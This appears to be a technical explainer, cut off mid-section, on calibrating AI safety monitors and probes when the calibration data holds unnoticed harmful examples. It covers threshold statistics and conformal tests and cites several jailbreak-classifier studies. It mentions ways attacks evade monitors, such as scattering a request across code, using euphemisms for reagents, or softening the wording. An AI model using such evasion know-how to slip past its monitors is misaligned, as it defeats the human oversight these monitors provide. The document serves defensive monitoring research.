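# Calibrating AI safety monitors on data that contains the behaviour they should detect

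## How a monitor is calibrated and how the behaviour gets into the data

A safety monitor is a program that checks an AI system's inputs, its outputs, or the full record of a run by an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps). It raises an alarm when it finds something its developer wants to stop or investigate, such as a request for help with a weapon, a user in a suicidal crisis, or an agent copying files where they don't belong. Some developers fine-tune a language model to classify text as safe or unsafe. Others prompt a general-purpose model with a written policy, or train a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations and needs almost no extra compute.

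Most of these monitors give each example a score and raise an alarm if the score is above a fixed threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for Google's probes as 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Calibration means choosing τ. Developers usually run the monitor over a large body of data that they take to be harmless, and set τ so that only a tolerable few of those examples would raise an alarm. But nobody has read all of that data. If it contains the behaviour the monitor should detect, it is contaminated, and the threshold is set partly using examples that should have scored above it.

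### A threshold on 10,000 conversations

For example, a developer might calibrate a monitor on 10,000 conversations from ordinary users, assuming that all of them are harmless. The developer scores each conversation with the monitor and places the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, so that ten conversations raise an alarm. Ten in 10,000, or 0.1%, is the alarm budget (α), the rate of alarms that the developer has decided to accept on the calibration set.

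Now suppose that four of the 10,000 examples actually contain the behaviour, and that their scores rank 2nd, 5th, 9th and 400th. An example is a positive if it contains the behaviour, whether or not anyone has noticed, and a negative otherwise. The quantities that describe the monitor are then as follows.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | share of all examples that raise an alarm, rightly or wrongly | 10 of 10,000, or 0.1% |
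| False positive rate (FPR) | share of negatives that raise an alarm | 7 of 9,996, or 0.07% |
| True positive rate (TPR), also called recall or power | share of positives that raise an alarm | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Contamination rate (ε) | share of positives in data treated as free of them | 4 of 10,000, or 0.04% |
| Prevalence | share of positives in the traffic that reaches the monitor in use | also 0.04%, if the sample is typical of that traffic |
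| AUROC | probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative | 0.99 |

The developer wanted a false positive rate of 0.1% and believes the monitor has it. But the procedure set the flag rate to 0.1%, and the two rates are equal only when the calibration set contains no positives.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts counted as benign. For the earlier version of its system, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic searched for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the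 false positive rate under several caps, one of them 5% on single-turn WildChat queries. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted average of error rates instead of fixing a budget for false positives. They give the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks.

A false-positive budget gives some protection against false alarms but does not limit the share of unsafe examples that score below the threshold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that if the developer sets the threshold to flag a share q of m independent safe examples, the true FPR stays below q + √(ln(2/δ)/2m) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the added margin is about 1.4 percentage points, far more than a budget of 0.1%. Ordinary sampling error is much smaller than this worst case. A threshold that flags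 the ten highest of the 10,000 scores will usually give an FPR between 0.05% and 0.18% on new safe examples of the same kind. The proof applies only if the examples used to set the threshold really are safe.

AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it can mislead when the behaviour is rare. If the four positives in the example were at ranks 101 to 104, each would score below 100 negatives and above the other 9,896. AUROC would still be 0.99, but the monitor would catch none of them. Karne measured a milder version of this on real monitors. One linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on indirectly worded harmful requests. At its 1% threshold, it flagged 43% of those requests, and only 21% of the ones the protected model was willing to answer.

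All these rates depend on what counts as one example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages contain them. A monitor that checks a response while the model is still writing it has many chances to raise a false alarm, so *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk over whole sequences, counting a safe sequence as a false alarm if the monitor's score crosses the threshold at any step.

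### Why rare behaviour forces low budgets

An FPR of 1% sounds respectable. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is positive, and that a million conversations pass through the monitor. They include 100 positives and 999,900 negatives. Even if the monitor catches every positive, the negatives produce 9,999 false alarms, about 100 for each true one. In general, with prevalence π, the share of alarms that are true is

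π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

When π is tiny, the proportion of alarms that are false depends mainly on the FPR. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% still leaves ten false alarms for each true one, and it has to fall to 0.01% before false and true alarms are equal in number.

The example goes back to *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson's 2000 article on software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson first showed that if a medical test is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagined a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and an FPR of one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are true. Lowering the TPR to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, whereas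 raising the FPR to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%.

Axelsson cared about that share because a person has to answer the alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. This evidence is indirect, and a company with automated triage might tolerate more false alarms. Even so, the field took a long time to get near his numbers. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred.

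A prevalence of one in 10,000 (0.01%) is realistic for AI systems too. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, though it warns that such figures may change materially as its methods mature. The behaviour a monitor should detect may be rarer still among agents. IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by the company, and no real conversation reached the highest level.

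Contamination matters mainly when the budget is low. In a calibration set of 10,000 conversations, a budget of 10% puts 1,000 above the threshold, and four conversations that contain the behaviour hardly move it. With a budget of 0.1%, only ten conversations determine the threshold, and three of them may contain the behaviour.

### Three places where positives can sit

Unnoticed examples of the behaviour in the data used to train the monitor's scoring can lower the scores of similar behaviour, which worsens the ranking whatever the threshold. In the calibration set, they do not change the scores but can raise the threshold, because those with high scores count towards the alarm budget. In the "negative" half of a test set, they affect only the measured performance. Correct alarms on these examples are counted as false, so the monitor can look worse than it is.

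In the worked example, removing the positives at ranks 2, 5 and 9 while keeping the budget at ten alarms lowers the threshold from just below rank 10 to just below rank 13. Contamination had therefore raised the threshold by three ranks. In later use, the monitor will miss any positives that score within that gap, and there might be many or none.

Damage to the score is harder to picture because it can't be undone by moving a single number back. It is most direct in anomaly detectors, which learn what normal behaviour looks like from unlabelled data. In the extreme case, called masking, the positives in that data can change what the detector learns as normal so much that they no longer stand out.

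Kramár and colleagues used random user traffic, with personal details removed, as benign examples for training their probes, choosing the threshold and testing. The training traffic came from one Google product and the rest from another, but any of these sets could still contain attacks. Treating random traffic as benign is reasonable when attacks are rare, but a large sample may still include some. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of containing at least one attack.

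### Why clean data is hard to get

Checking a calibration set of 10,000 conversations by hand would take more than 300 hours at two minutes each, and would turn up only four positives. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), a statistics paper on this problem, describes such labelling as often impractical and explains why a small clean set is not always enough. With n calibration examples, the smallest p-value a new example can receive is on the order of 1/n. A set of 1,000 checked conversations is therefore too small for a budget of 0.01%, which would be a tenth of a conversation.

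The readers would also miss some cases. OpenAI has described signals of self-harm that are subtle, spread over several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations, even though those users are not trying to hide anything. Attackers deliberately disguise what they are doing. Cunningham and colleagues report jailbreaks that scatter a harmful question across the functions of a computer program for the model to reassemble, and others in which the model refers to dangerous reagents as food flavourings. Someone who skims the output may see nothing wrong with it.

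Other cases remain ambiguous even to a careful reader. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble defensive ones. Their experts labelled a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a known vulnerability as benign, but a stricter policy might well count it as harmful. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether a model's responses to users in distress were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Their agreement on which conversations show distress could be higher or lower. If people disagree about what counts as the behaviour, the contamination rate is also disputed, because the same data can be clean under one definition and contaminated under another.

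Developers can also calibrate on harmless examples written to order or taken from a benchmark. Such data can be clean by construction, but it doesn't look like real traffic, so a threshold set on it may not hold in use. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites Sommer and Paxson's similar criticism of intrusion detectors, that models trained on benchmark data rarely carry over to the variety of a live network. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports the same problem with agent guardrails. Its calibrated thresholds raised no alarm on any of 192 calibration replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. That false alarm rate did not hold on legitimate tasks with new templates and source formats, where the thresholds flagged 7.8% of Luna's replies and 35.9% of Sol's. The stricter threshold had also cut the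 detections for Luna from 11 of 19 positives to 1.

Prompt length alone can change a monitor's false positive rate at a fixed threshold. The worst-affected probe that Kramár and colleagues tried had a rate of 1.1% on short benign prompts and 82% on very long ones, while the rate for the probe they selected rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%. Even real conversations from another source are an imperfect substitute for the traffic a monitor will see in deployment. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. The researchers suggest that training data closer to that traffic could yield better classifiers.

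Karne's experiment suggests that running an existing classifier over real traffic and dropping whatever it flags would remove the positives that are easiest to catch and leave most of the disguised ones. The experiment used 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect wordings with the same intent. Llama Guard 3, an openly available classifier from Meta, flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. Filtering would probably also remove harmless conversations that look bad, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. In real use, these are the negatives that score close to the threshold, so a threshold set without them is too low.

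So developers continue to calibrate on real traffic that contains an unknown number of positives. They need to know whether this contamination reduces detection of rare true positives, by how much, and what they can do about it without reading all the traffic.

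## Jailbreak classifiers with thresholds set on user conversations

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers, and stop exchanges that would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping anyone purify restricted chemicals.

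Anthropic trained the first version of its classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), without user traffic. It had a language model write harmful and harmless examples for each category, then varied them by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaking tricks. Outside contractors supplied the extra pool of harmless text. Some of these examples may be mislabelled, but the data used to train the classifiers' score could not have included an unnoticed attack by one of Anthropic's own users.

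User conversations did affect the thresholds, because false positives on WildChat were capped. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% without them. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the caps with the simpler budget of 0.1% on WildChat.

Their later systems have two stages. A classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. In the first such system, the 0.1% budget applied only to the second classifier. For the first classifier, the researchers chose a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards). At that threshold, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Because the threshold comes from known attacks, attacks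 hidden in WildChat can't distort it. But this method puts no limit on false alarms, so it suits a stage where an alarm leads only to extra computation.

The production version uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its first stage. Anthropic tested it in a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic before a system takes over, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

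### A flag rate on real traffic is not a false positive rate

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, so it is a flag rate. In their conclusion, however, they call the improvement over the earlier system a reduction in the false positive rate.

A flag rate of 0.05% means five alarms in 10,000 exchanges. If one of those exchanges is an attack and the system catches every attack, four alarms are false and the false positive rate is 0.04%. If four are attacks, only one alarm is false and the false positive rate is 0.01%. The same flag rate is therefore compatible with different false positive rates, though the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The system also can't have caught more than five attacks per 10,000 exchanges, but the flag rate doesn't measure how many it missed.

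The main text of the 2026 paper doesn't report how many of the flagged exchanges were truly harmful, which someone would have to read them to find out. The headline production figure in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones either. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with that figure, but their own version of the earlier design, with its threshold set at 0.1% of WildChat, refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a stricter limit on alarms or other differences between the systems, rather than the new design.

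A false positive rate can depend heavily on what counts as a flag. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence against malicious instructions in text that a model reads from users and tools. The defence can allow a request, deny it or refer it to a person. Without its optional review by a language model, it had a false positive rate of 11.70% if referrals counted as alarms and 1.51% if only denials did. Neither rate shows that it referred 68.5% of all requests to a person.

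### The mixture formula

Suppose that a calibration set has N examples, of which a share ε are positives that nobody has noticed. The developer sets the threshold so that a share α of the whole set raises an alarm. There are (1 − ε)N negatives and a share FPR of them raise an alarm; there are εN positives and a share TPR of them raise an alarm. Adding up the alarms and dividing by N gives

α = (1 − ε) · FPR + ε · TPR.

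The calibration set of 10,000 conversations described earlier contained four positives. Three of them scored above the threshold, along with seven negatives. The formula gives 0.9996 × 0.07% + 0.0004 × 75% = 0.1%, which is equal to the budget.

The budget α is thus a weighted average of the two rates, so it lies between them. If a monitor does better than chance at its threshold, its TPR is above α and its FPR is below α. If the positives score lower than ordinary text, perhaps because attackers have made them especially bland, FPR is slightly above α.

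When the false positive rate is below the budget, fewer harmless users are flagged, but the threshold is higher than the developer intended, so the monitor misses more positives. This loss matters when the developer meant to accept a certain rate of false alarms and catch as much as possible at that rate. If the real constraint is the number of alarms that staff can read, it is right to fix the flag rate, and the budget is meant to include positives.

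How much FPR falls depends on ε relative to α. Positives make up a share ε · TPR / α of the alarms in the calibration set, which is at most ε/α. At a contamination rate of 0.1%, positives make up at most 1% of the alarms when α is 10%, but they could make up all of them when α is 0.1%.

Because FPR can't be negative, ε · TPR can't exceed α, and therefore

TPR ≤ α/ε.

This ceiling matters once ε is larger than α. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are unnoticed positives and the threshold allows ten alarms. The classifier can then flag at most ten positives, so TPR can't exceed 10%. A better classifier would not help, because even one that ranked all 100 positives first would catch only ten of them. A larger sample from the same source would not help either, because the number of allowed alarms and the number of positives would grow together. The developer has to allow more alarms or remove positives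 from the set.

The formula describes the positives in the calibration set, and the results carry over to later traffic only if the positives there have similar scores. Suppose the calibration set contains crude jailbreaks and later traffic contains subtle ones. The crude jailbreaks raise the threshold, and because the subtle ones score lower, TPR on them could be far below the ceiling.

### A worked example

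Suppose that a monitor's scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of 0 for negatives and 4 for positives. This is a good monitor, with an AUROC of about 0.998. The table shows what happens when the developer sets a budget of 0.1% on data with different contamination rates.

| Contamination rate (ε) | ε/α | Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.09 | 0.100% | 82% |
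| 0.01% | 0.1 | 3.12 | 0.092% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3.44 | 0.029% | 71% |
| 1% | 10 | 5.28 | 0.000006% | 10% |

With one positive in 10,000, the monitor loses about one percentage point of detection. With one in 1,000, it loses eleven percentage points, and false alarms fall to under a third of the intended rate. With one in 100, the threshold rises above the average positive. The monitor then makes almost no false alarms and catches only the 10% of positives that the ceiling allows.

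The same contamination does less harm when the budget is larger. At α = 1%, the monitor's TPR is 95% on clean data and, after rounding, still 95% at ε = 0.1%. It drops to 85% at ε = 1%, where ε again equals α.

Contamination does less damage to a weaker monitor. If the positives have a mean of only 2, a contamination rate of 1% cuts TPR at a 0.1% budget from 14% to 7%. That monitor loses half its detections, while the stronger one loses almost nine tenths. The weaker monitor's positives still take up about 70% of the alarm budget, but they raise the threshold only from 3.09 to about 3.45, compared with 5.28 for the stronger monitor. Anthropic's classifiers are closer to the stronger monitor, at least on known attacks. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, Cunningham and colleagues found that only about 1.4% of attacks got past their best probe.

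Low contamination affects the false positive rate far less than ordinary sampling error does in a set of 10,000 examples. Contamination of 0.01%, for instance, shifts the rate from 0.1% to 0.092%.

Whether a real pool falls in the mild or the severe part of the table depends largely on what counts as a positive. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably rare in ordinary chat, so a 0.1% budget could work for a classifier calibrated on unfiltered conversations. The same pool will contain many more positives for a general monitor that also covers hate speech, fraud and sexual content, so ε could easily exceed α.

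### The choice of pool can matter more than contamination

Karne tested seven monitors of this broader type: four language models that classify text, two probes, and a method that compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. For the calibration set, he took the first user message from each of 10,000 WildChat conversations. He excluded conversations labelled toxic in WildChat, very long messages, duplicates, and anything that overlapped with his training data. He set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of the remaining messages. At those thresholds, every monitor caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the protected model refuses than of those it answers, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4 depending on the monitor and the wording. Softer wording made the model more likely to answer and the monitors less likely to flag the request.

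Karne then built a second pool by applying the same filters to LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of real conversations with language models. The thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts. Raising the thresholds to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts reduced the share of WildChat prompts flagged to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

The higher thresholds let many more harmful requests through. Karne counted misses among 344 requests that the protected model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when he phrased them more softly.

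| Monitor | Missed at 1% on WildChat | Missed at 1% on LMSYS |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 328 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

By the mixture formula, contamination would have lowered the false positive rate from 1% to 0.5% only if at least 0.5% of the pool were unnoticed positives, even if the monitor caught all of them. Lowering it to 0.2% would have required at least 0.8%. If only one prompt in 10,000 were positive, contamination would lower the rate from 1% to no less than 0.99%. Changing the pool therefore had the same effect on these thresholds as 50 to 80 times that much contamination.

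This comparison assumes that the extra LMSYS alarms are false, but some may be correct. The pools differ in ways that could affect the false positive rate. About 79% of the LMSYS prompts are in English (against 46% for WildChat), and 28% contain placeholders for removed personal details. But the LMSYS pool might also contain more harmful requests that the toxicity filter missed. If the monitors had the same 1% false positive rate on both pools, harmful requests making up between 1% and 2.6% of the LMSYS pool could explain the extra alarms. The share would have to be somewhat higher if the monitors caught only some of those requests.

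The right threshold depends on which explanation is correct. If harmless LMSYS prompts score higher, a developer whose users resemble LMSYS users needs the higher threshold to keep false alarms down. If the extra alarms are correct, raising the threshold loses correct detections with no benefit. The flag rates alone can't distinguish these cases, but a person could do so by reading the flagged prompts. A monitor that flags 1% of a pool of 10,000 prompts flags 100, which would take about three and a half hours to read at two minutes each.

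Cunningham and colleagues calibrated four systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but all four refused less of Anthropic's production traffic, between 0.036% and 0.073%. WildChat might contain more attacks than Claude's traffic, or more harmless conversations that look like attacks. Their probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, although all of them flagged the same share of WildChat. A monitor with one threshold can therefore have quite different false positive rates for a chemist and a typical chatbot user.

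A mismatch between training data and calibration data can do even more damage. In an early attempt to improve Qwen3Guard, one of the four text classifiers, Karne took the harmless training prompts from the OpenAssistant collection but still set the threshold on WildChat. The threshold rose above 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every version he trained this way, and one version caught fewer harmful requests than the original classifier. He then switched to WildChat prompts for training as well, keeping them separate from the calibration set.

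### Filtering the pool or leaving it as it is

Karne's toxicity filter is attractive because it is most likely to remove blunt requests, which would raise the threshold most. The indirect requests it leaves behind have little effect on the threshold. Llama Guard 3, for example, seldom flags such requests at its 1% threshold, so they would account for few of the alarms it is allowed.

The filter also removes harmless conversations that look harmful, which can push the false positive rate above its target. Suppose the filter drops 1% of all harmless conversations, the monitor would flag half of those, and the developer sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of the conversations that remain. In unfiltered traffic, the false positive rate would be about 0.6%, six times the target. If the developer had set the threshold without filtering, and one conversation in 10,000 was harmful, the rate would have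 been at least 0.09%.

Leaving positives in the pool makes the monitor miss more positives, whereas removing harmless conversations causes more false alarms. One way to compare these errors is to look at the conversations that the filter removes and the monitor would have flagged. If most of them are harmless, filtering moves the false positive rate further from its target than leaving them in would have. This is likely when the behaviour is rare, because an imperfect filter then removes far more harmless conversations than positives.

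For a narrow monitor like Anthropic's, a general toxicity filter would probably do more harm than good. Filtering is easier to defend for Karne's broad monitors, which have a budget of 1%, because more than 1% of the prompts in unfiltered WildChat could well be ones those monitors should flag, and the ceiling would then apply. Filtering is also harmless if the same filter sits in front of the deployed monitor, since the monitor will never receive the kind of conversations that the filter removed from its calibration set. A developer could instead trim only the highest scores, which the next section discusses.

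### A harmful request labelled benign

When a test set's negatives include unnoticed positives, the mixture formula gives the measured false positive rate (FPR) instead of the alarm budget. If one in 1,000 of the examples labelled negative were really positive, a monitor with a true FPR of 0.1% and a true positive rate of 80% would have a measured FPR of 0.18%.

The audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found a jailbreak attempt that had been labelled benign. Their test corpus has 5,000 texts, 1,521 of them labelled benign. The labels came with the source collections or with the templates that generated some of the texts, and nobody checked them independently. The full defence flagged 143 texts labelled benign that a simpler set of rules had not, and the researchers read eight of these, drawn at random. Four were ordinary questions, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. One was an explicit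 request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, followed by a string of text designed to get past safeguards, so the defence was right to flag it. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which the corpus has no category for.

The researchers caution that two anomalies in eight are "not a rate estimate". For the hijacking request alone, one case in eight is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about half of the 143. The sample also provides little information about the other 1,378 benign texts, because mislabelled positives are concentrated among the texts that trigger alarms. In the worked example with a contamination rate of 0.01%, positives make up about 8% of the examples above the threshold. Reading a few false positives can therefore quickly reveal whether a test set has this problem, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how common the problem is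 in the whole set.

### Google's probes and a weighted error

Kramár and colleagues' probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini, Google's model. The researchers class random user traffic, synthetic prompts and tests written for other purposes as "overtriggering" data, meaning benign material on which a probe should not fire. They don't mention searching for real attacks when they describe the data.

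Real attacks among the overtriggering prompts hardly matter in the training set, which contains only 1,206 short prompts of this kind. Even if all of them were user traffic and one in 10,000 users was planning an attack, there would be only an 11% chance that they included any attack. At the same prevalence, the 33,132 overtriggering prompts in the test set would contain about three attacks. One of the probes, designed with the help of the automated search program AlphaEvolve, flagged 0.1% of that set, or about 33 prompts, so up to a tenth of its measured false positives could be real attacks. The share could be higher because the test set consists entirely of coding prompts, where attacks may well be more common than in ordinary chat.

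A larger number of attack-like examples labelled benign could damage the score itself. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests and 1,350 ordinary prompts, the classifier caught 42% of the indirect requests that the protected model answers. When he added to the training data 1,350 safe prompts from OR-Bench, a collection written to resemble harmful requests, the figure fell to 4%. The classifier had learned to treat the indirect style of the OR-Bench prompts as a sign of safety. Those prompts are harmless, so this was not contamination, but real attacks in that style would presumably have the same effect if they were labelled benign. The OR-Bench prompts made up half of the harmless examples, far more than random traffic is likely to contain.

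The threshold in Kramár and colleagues' system is less sensitive to contamination than a fixed budget is. They choose it by minimising a weighted error on two validation sets, one of overtriggering prompts and the other of attacks that experts have labelled. With their weights, this amounts to minimising 10 · FPR + (1 − TPR). If a share ε of the overtriggering prompts are attacks, and if these score like the labelled ones, the quantity they actually minimise is

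1 + 10(1 − ε) · FPR − (1 − 10ε) · TPR.

Contamination at rate ε multiplies the credit for each attack caught by 1 − 10ε. This lowers the credit by a thousandth at ε = 0.01% and by a tenth at 1%. At 10%, the credit falls to zero, and the best threshold is one that never raises an alarm.

For a fair comparison with a fixed budget, the weight in the worked example has to be about 78 instead of 10, so that both methods choose the same threshold on clean data, with a TPR of 82%. At a contamination rate of 0.1%, the weighted error gives a TPR of 81% and the fixed budget 71%. At 1%, the weighted error gives 70% and the fixed budget 10%. The weighted method's TPR falls less because the labelled attacks still favour a lower threshold, however many unnoticed attacks the traffic contains.

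In exchange, the developer gives up direct control over the number of alarms and needs a set of known attacks that resemble the ones real users will attempt. Such a set is hard to build. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of the expert-labelled attacks in the test set. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories containing the same request, the probe missed 42% at the same threshold.

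## Outlier tests with a contaminated calibration set

Conformal outlier detection is a statistical version of the fixed alarm budget. It provably keeps the false positive rate within the budget, provided the calibration set is clean. More recent work has established how positives in the set affect this guarantee and has compared several ways of removing them.

### From a score to a p-value

The method converts a monitor's score into a p-value, which is small when few calibration examples score as high as the new one.

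1. Score each of the n examples in the calibration set.
2. Score the new example and count the calibration examples that score at least as high. Then p = (1 + count) / (n + 1).
3. Raise an alarm if p ≤ α.

Suppose that ten harmless conversations have the scores 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.20, 0.23, 0.31, 0.38, 0.52 and 0.71, and that a new conversation scores 0.64. Only one of the ten has a score at least that high, so p = 2/11, or 18%. With α at 20%, the new conversation raises an alarm. No real monitor would use such a large α, but ten examples don't allow a much smaller one. Even a conversation that outscored all ten would have a p-value of 1/11, or 9%, so a monitor with α below that could never raise an alarm.

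If the new conversation is harmless and comes from the same population as the other ten, it is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/11, or 18%. By the same reasoning, the false positive rate is at most α for any n and any distribution of scores. This guarantee doesn't cover detection, so it holds even for a monitor that scores at random.

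With a calibration set of 10,000 and a budget of 0.1%, a conversation raises an alarm under this rule if it scores above the tenth highest calibration score. The developer in the earlier example put the threshold just below that score, so the conformal rule is stricter by one rank.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states that new negatives must be interchangeable with the calibration examples and that the scoring rule must be fixed before calibration. A developer who calibrates on the training data breaks the second requirement. The model has already learned to treat those examples as normal, so they may score lower than new negatives and make the threshold too low.

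The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Any one set may give a threshold that is too high or too low, and that error then affects every later test. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) finds that testing all new examples against the same calibration set multiplies the variance of the number of alarms by about 1 + (new examples / calibration examples). For a million conversations and a calibration set of 10,000, that is a factor of 101. A monitor with a false-alarm budget of 0.1% would raise 1,000 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 320 instead of 32.

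### One positive among the ten

Now suppose the calibration set has an eleventh conversation, an unnoticed positive that scores 0.90. Two of the eleven now score at least as high as 0.64, so the new conversation's p-value rises to 3/12, or 0.25, and it no longer raises an alarm. A harmless conversation raises an alarm only if it outscores all ten harmless ones in the calibration set. The chance of that is 1/11, so the false positive rate has fallen from 18% to 9%.

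If the hidden positive scored 0.10 instead, it would increase n without adding to the count. The p-value would then be 2/12, or 0.17, slightly lower than on clean data. A hidden positive therefore makes the test less likely to flag an outlier if it scores high, and slightly more likely if it scores low.

In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano turn this into a general result, their Lemma 2.2. Let the calibration set contain n₀ negatives and n₁ positives. Let Q be the threshold, which is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration score, and let F₁(Q) be the share of the hidden positives that score at or below it. Then the probability that a new negative raises an alarm satisfies

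P(p ≤ α) ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − E[F₁(Q)]),

where E is an average over calibration sets.

The left side is the false positive rate. On the right, 1 − F₁(Q) is the share of hidden positives above the threshold, which is the monitor's TPR on them, so the bracket is the average TPR minus α. The fraction in front is the ratio of positives to negatives, nearly ε/(1 − ε). In the notation used for jailbreak classifiers, the lemma therefore becomes

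FPR ≤ α − ε/(1 − ε) · (TPR − α).

This is the mixture formula solved for FPR. The lemma is a rigorous version for a calibration set of any size, where the threshold depends on chance.

### When the test stops being cautious

Contamination lowers the false positive rate if E[F₁(Q)] < 1 − α, which means that the hidden positives cross the threshold at an average rate above α, the target false positive rate. Bashari and colleagues call this condition Assumption 2.3 and expect it to hold if the detector is reasonably accurate and nobody has chosen the positives to evade it.

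The condition is fairly easy to meet. Even Llama Guard 3, the weakest monitor in Karne's comparison, caught 7% of the softly worded requests at a flag rate of 1%. The condition would fail if attackers wrote requests that the monitor scored as less suspicious than ordinary conversation. It could also fail if the monitor had been trained on data containing the same behaviour and therefore scored that behaviour as normal.

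Even then, the false positive rate can't rise by much. A hidden positive can only add to the count in the p-value. So a new negative raises an alarm only if 1 plus the number of calibration *negatives* that score at least as high is no more than α(n + 1). By the ranking argument, the probability of this is at most

α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1),

or roughly α/(1 − ε). With a budget of 1% and a contamination rate of 5%, the limit is 1.05%. It holds wherever the positives score, even if an attacker chose them after seeing every negative in the set. In the strict sense the test is then invalid, but hardly any developer would notice the difference.

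Earlier research on mislabelled data reached similar conclusions. Conformal classifiers output a set of possible labels designed to include the right one at a chosen rate. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) and *Adaptive Conformal Classification with Noisy Labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2024) show that, under certain assumptions, wrong labels in the calibration data often make these sets larger than necessary. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also analyses such effects.

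Sesia, Wang and Tong also proposed a correction that relies on a model of how true labels become wrong ones. Bashari and colleagues chose not to use it for outlier detection because such a model is hard to estimate there, and because the correction was designed for classes of roughly similar size, whereas outliers are far rarer than normal examples.

### Deleting high scores without reading them

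If hidden positives tend to score high, a developer can try to remove them by guessing how many the calibration set contains and deleting that many of the highest-scoring examples. The developer then calculates p-values from the rest. Bashari and colleagues call this method Naive-Trim.

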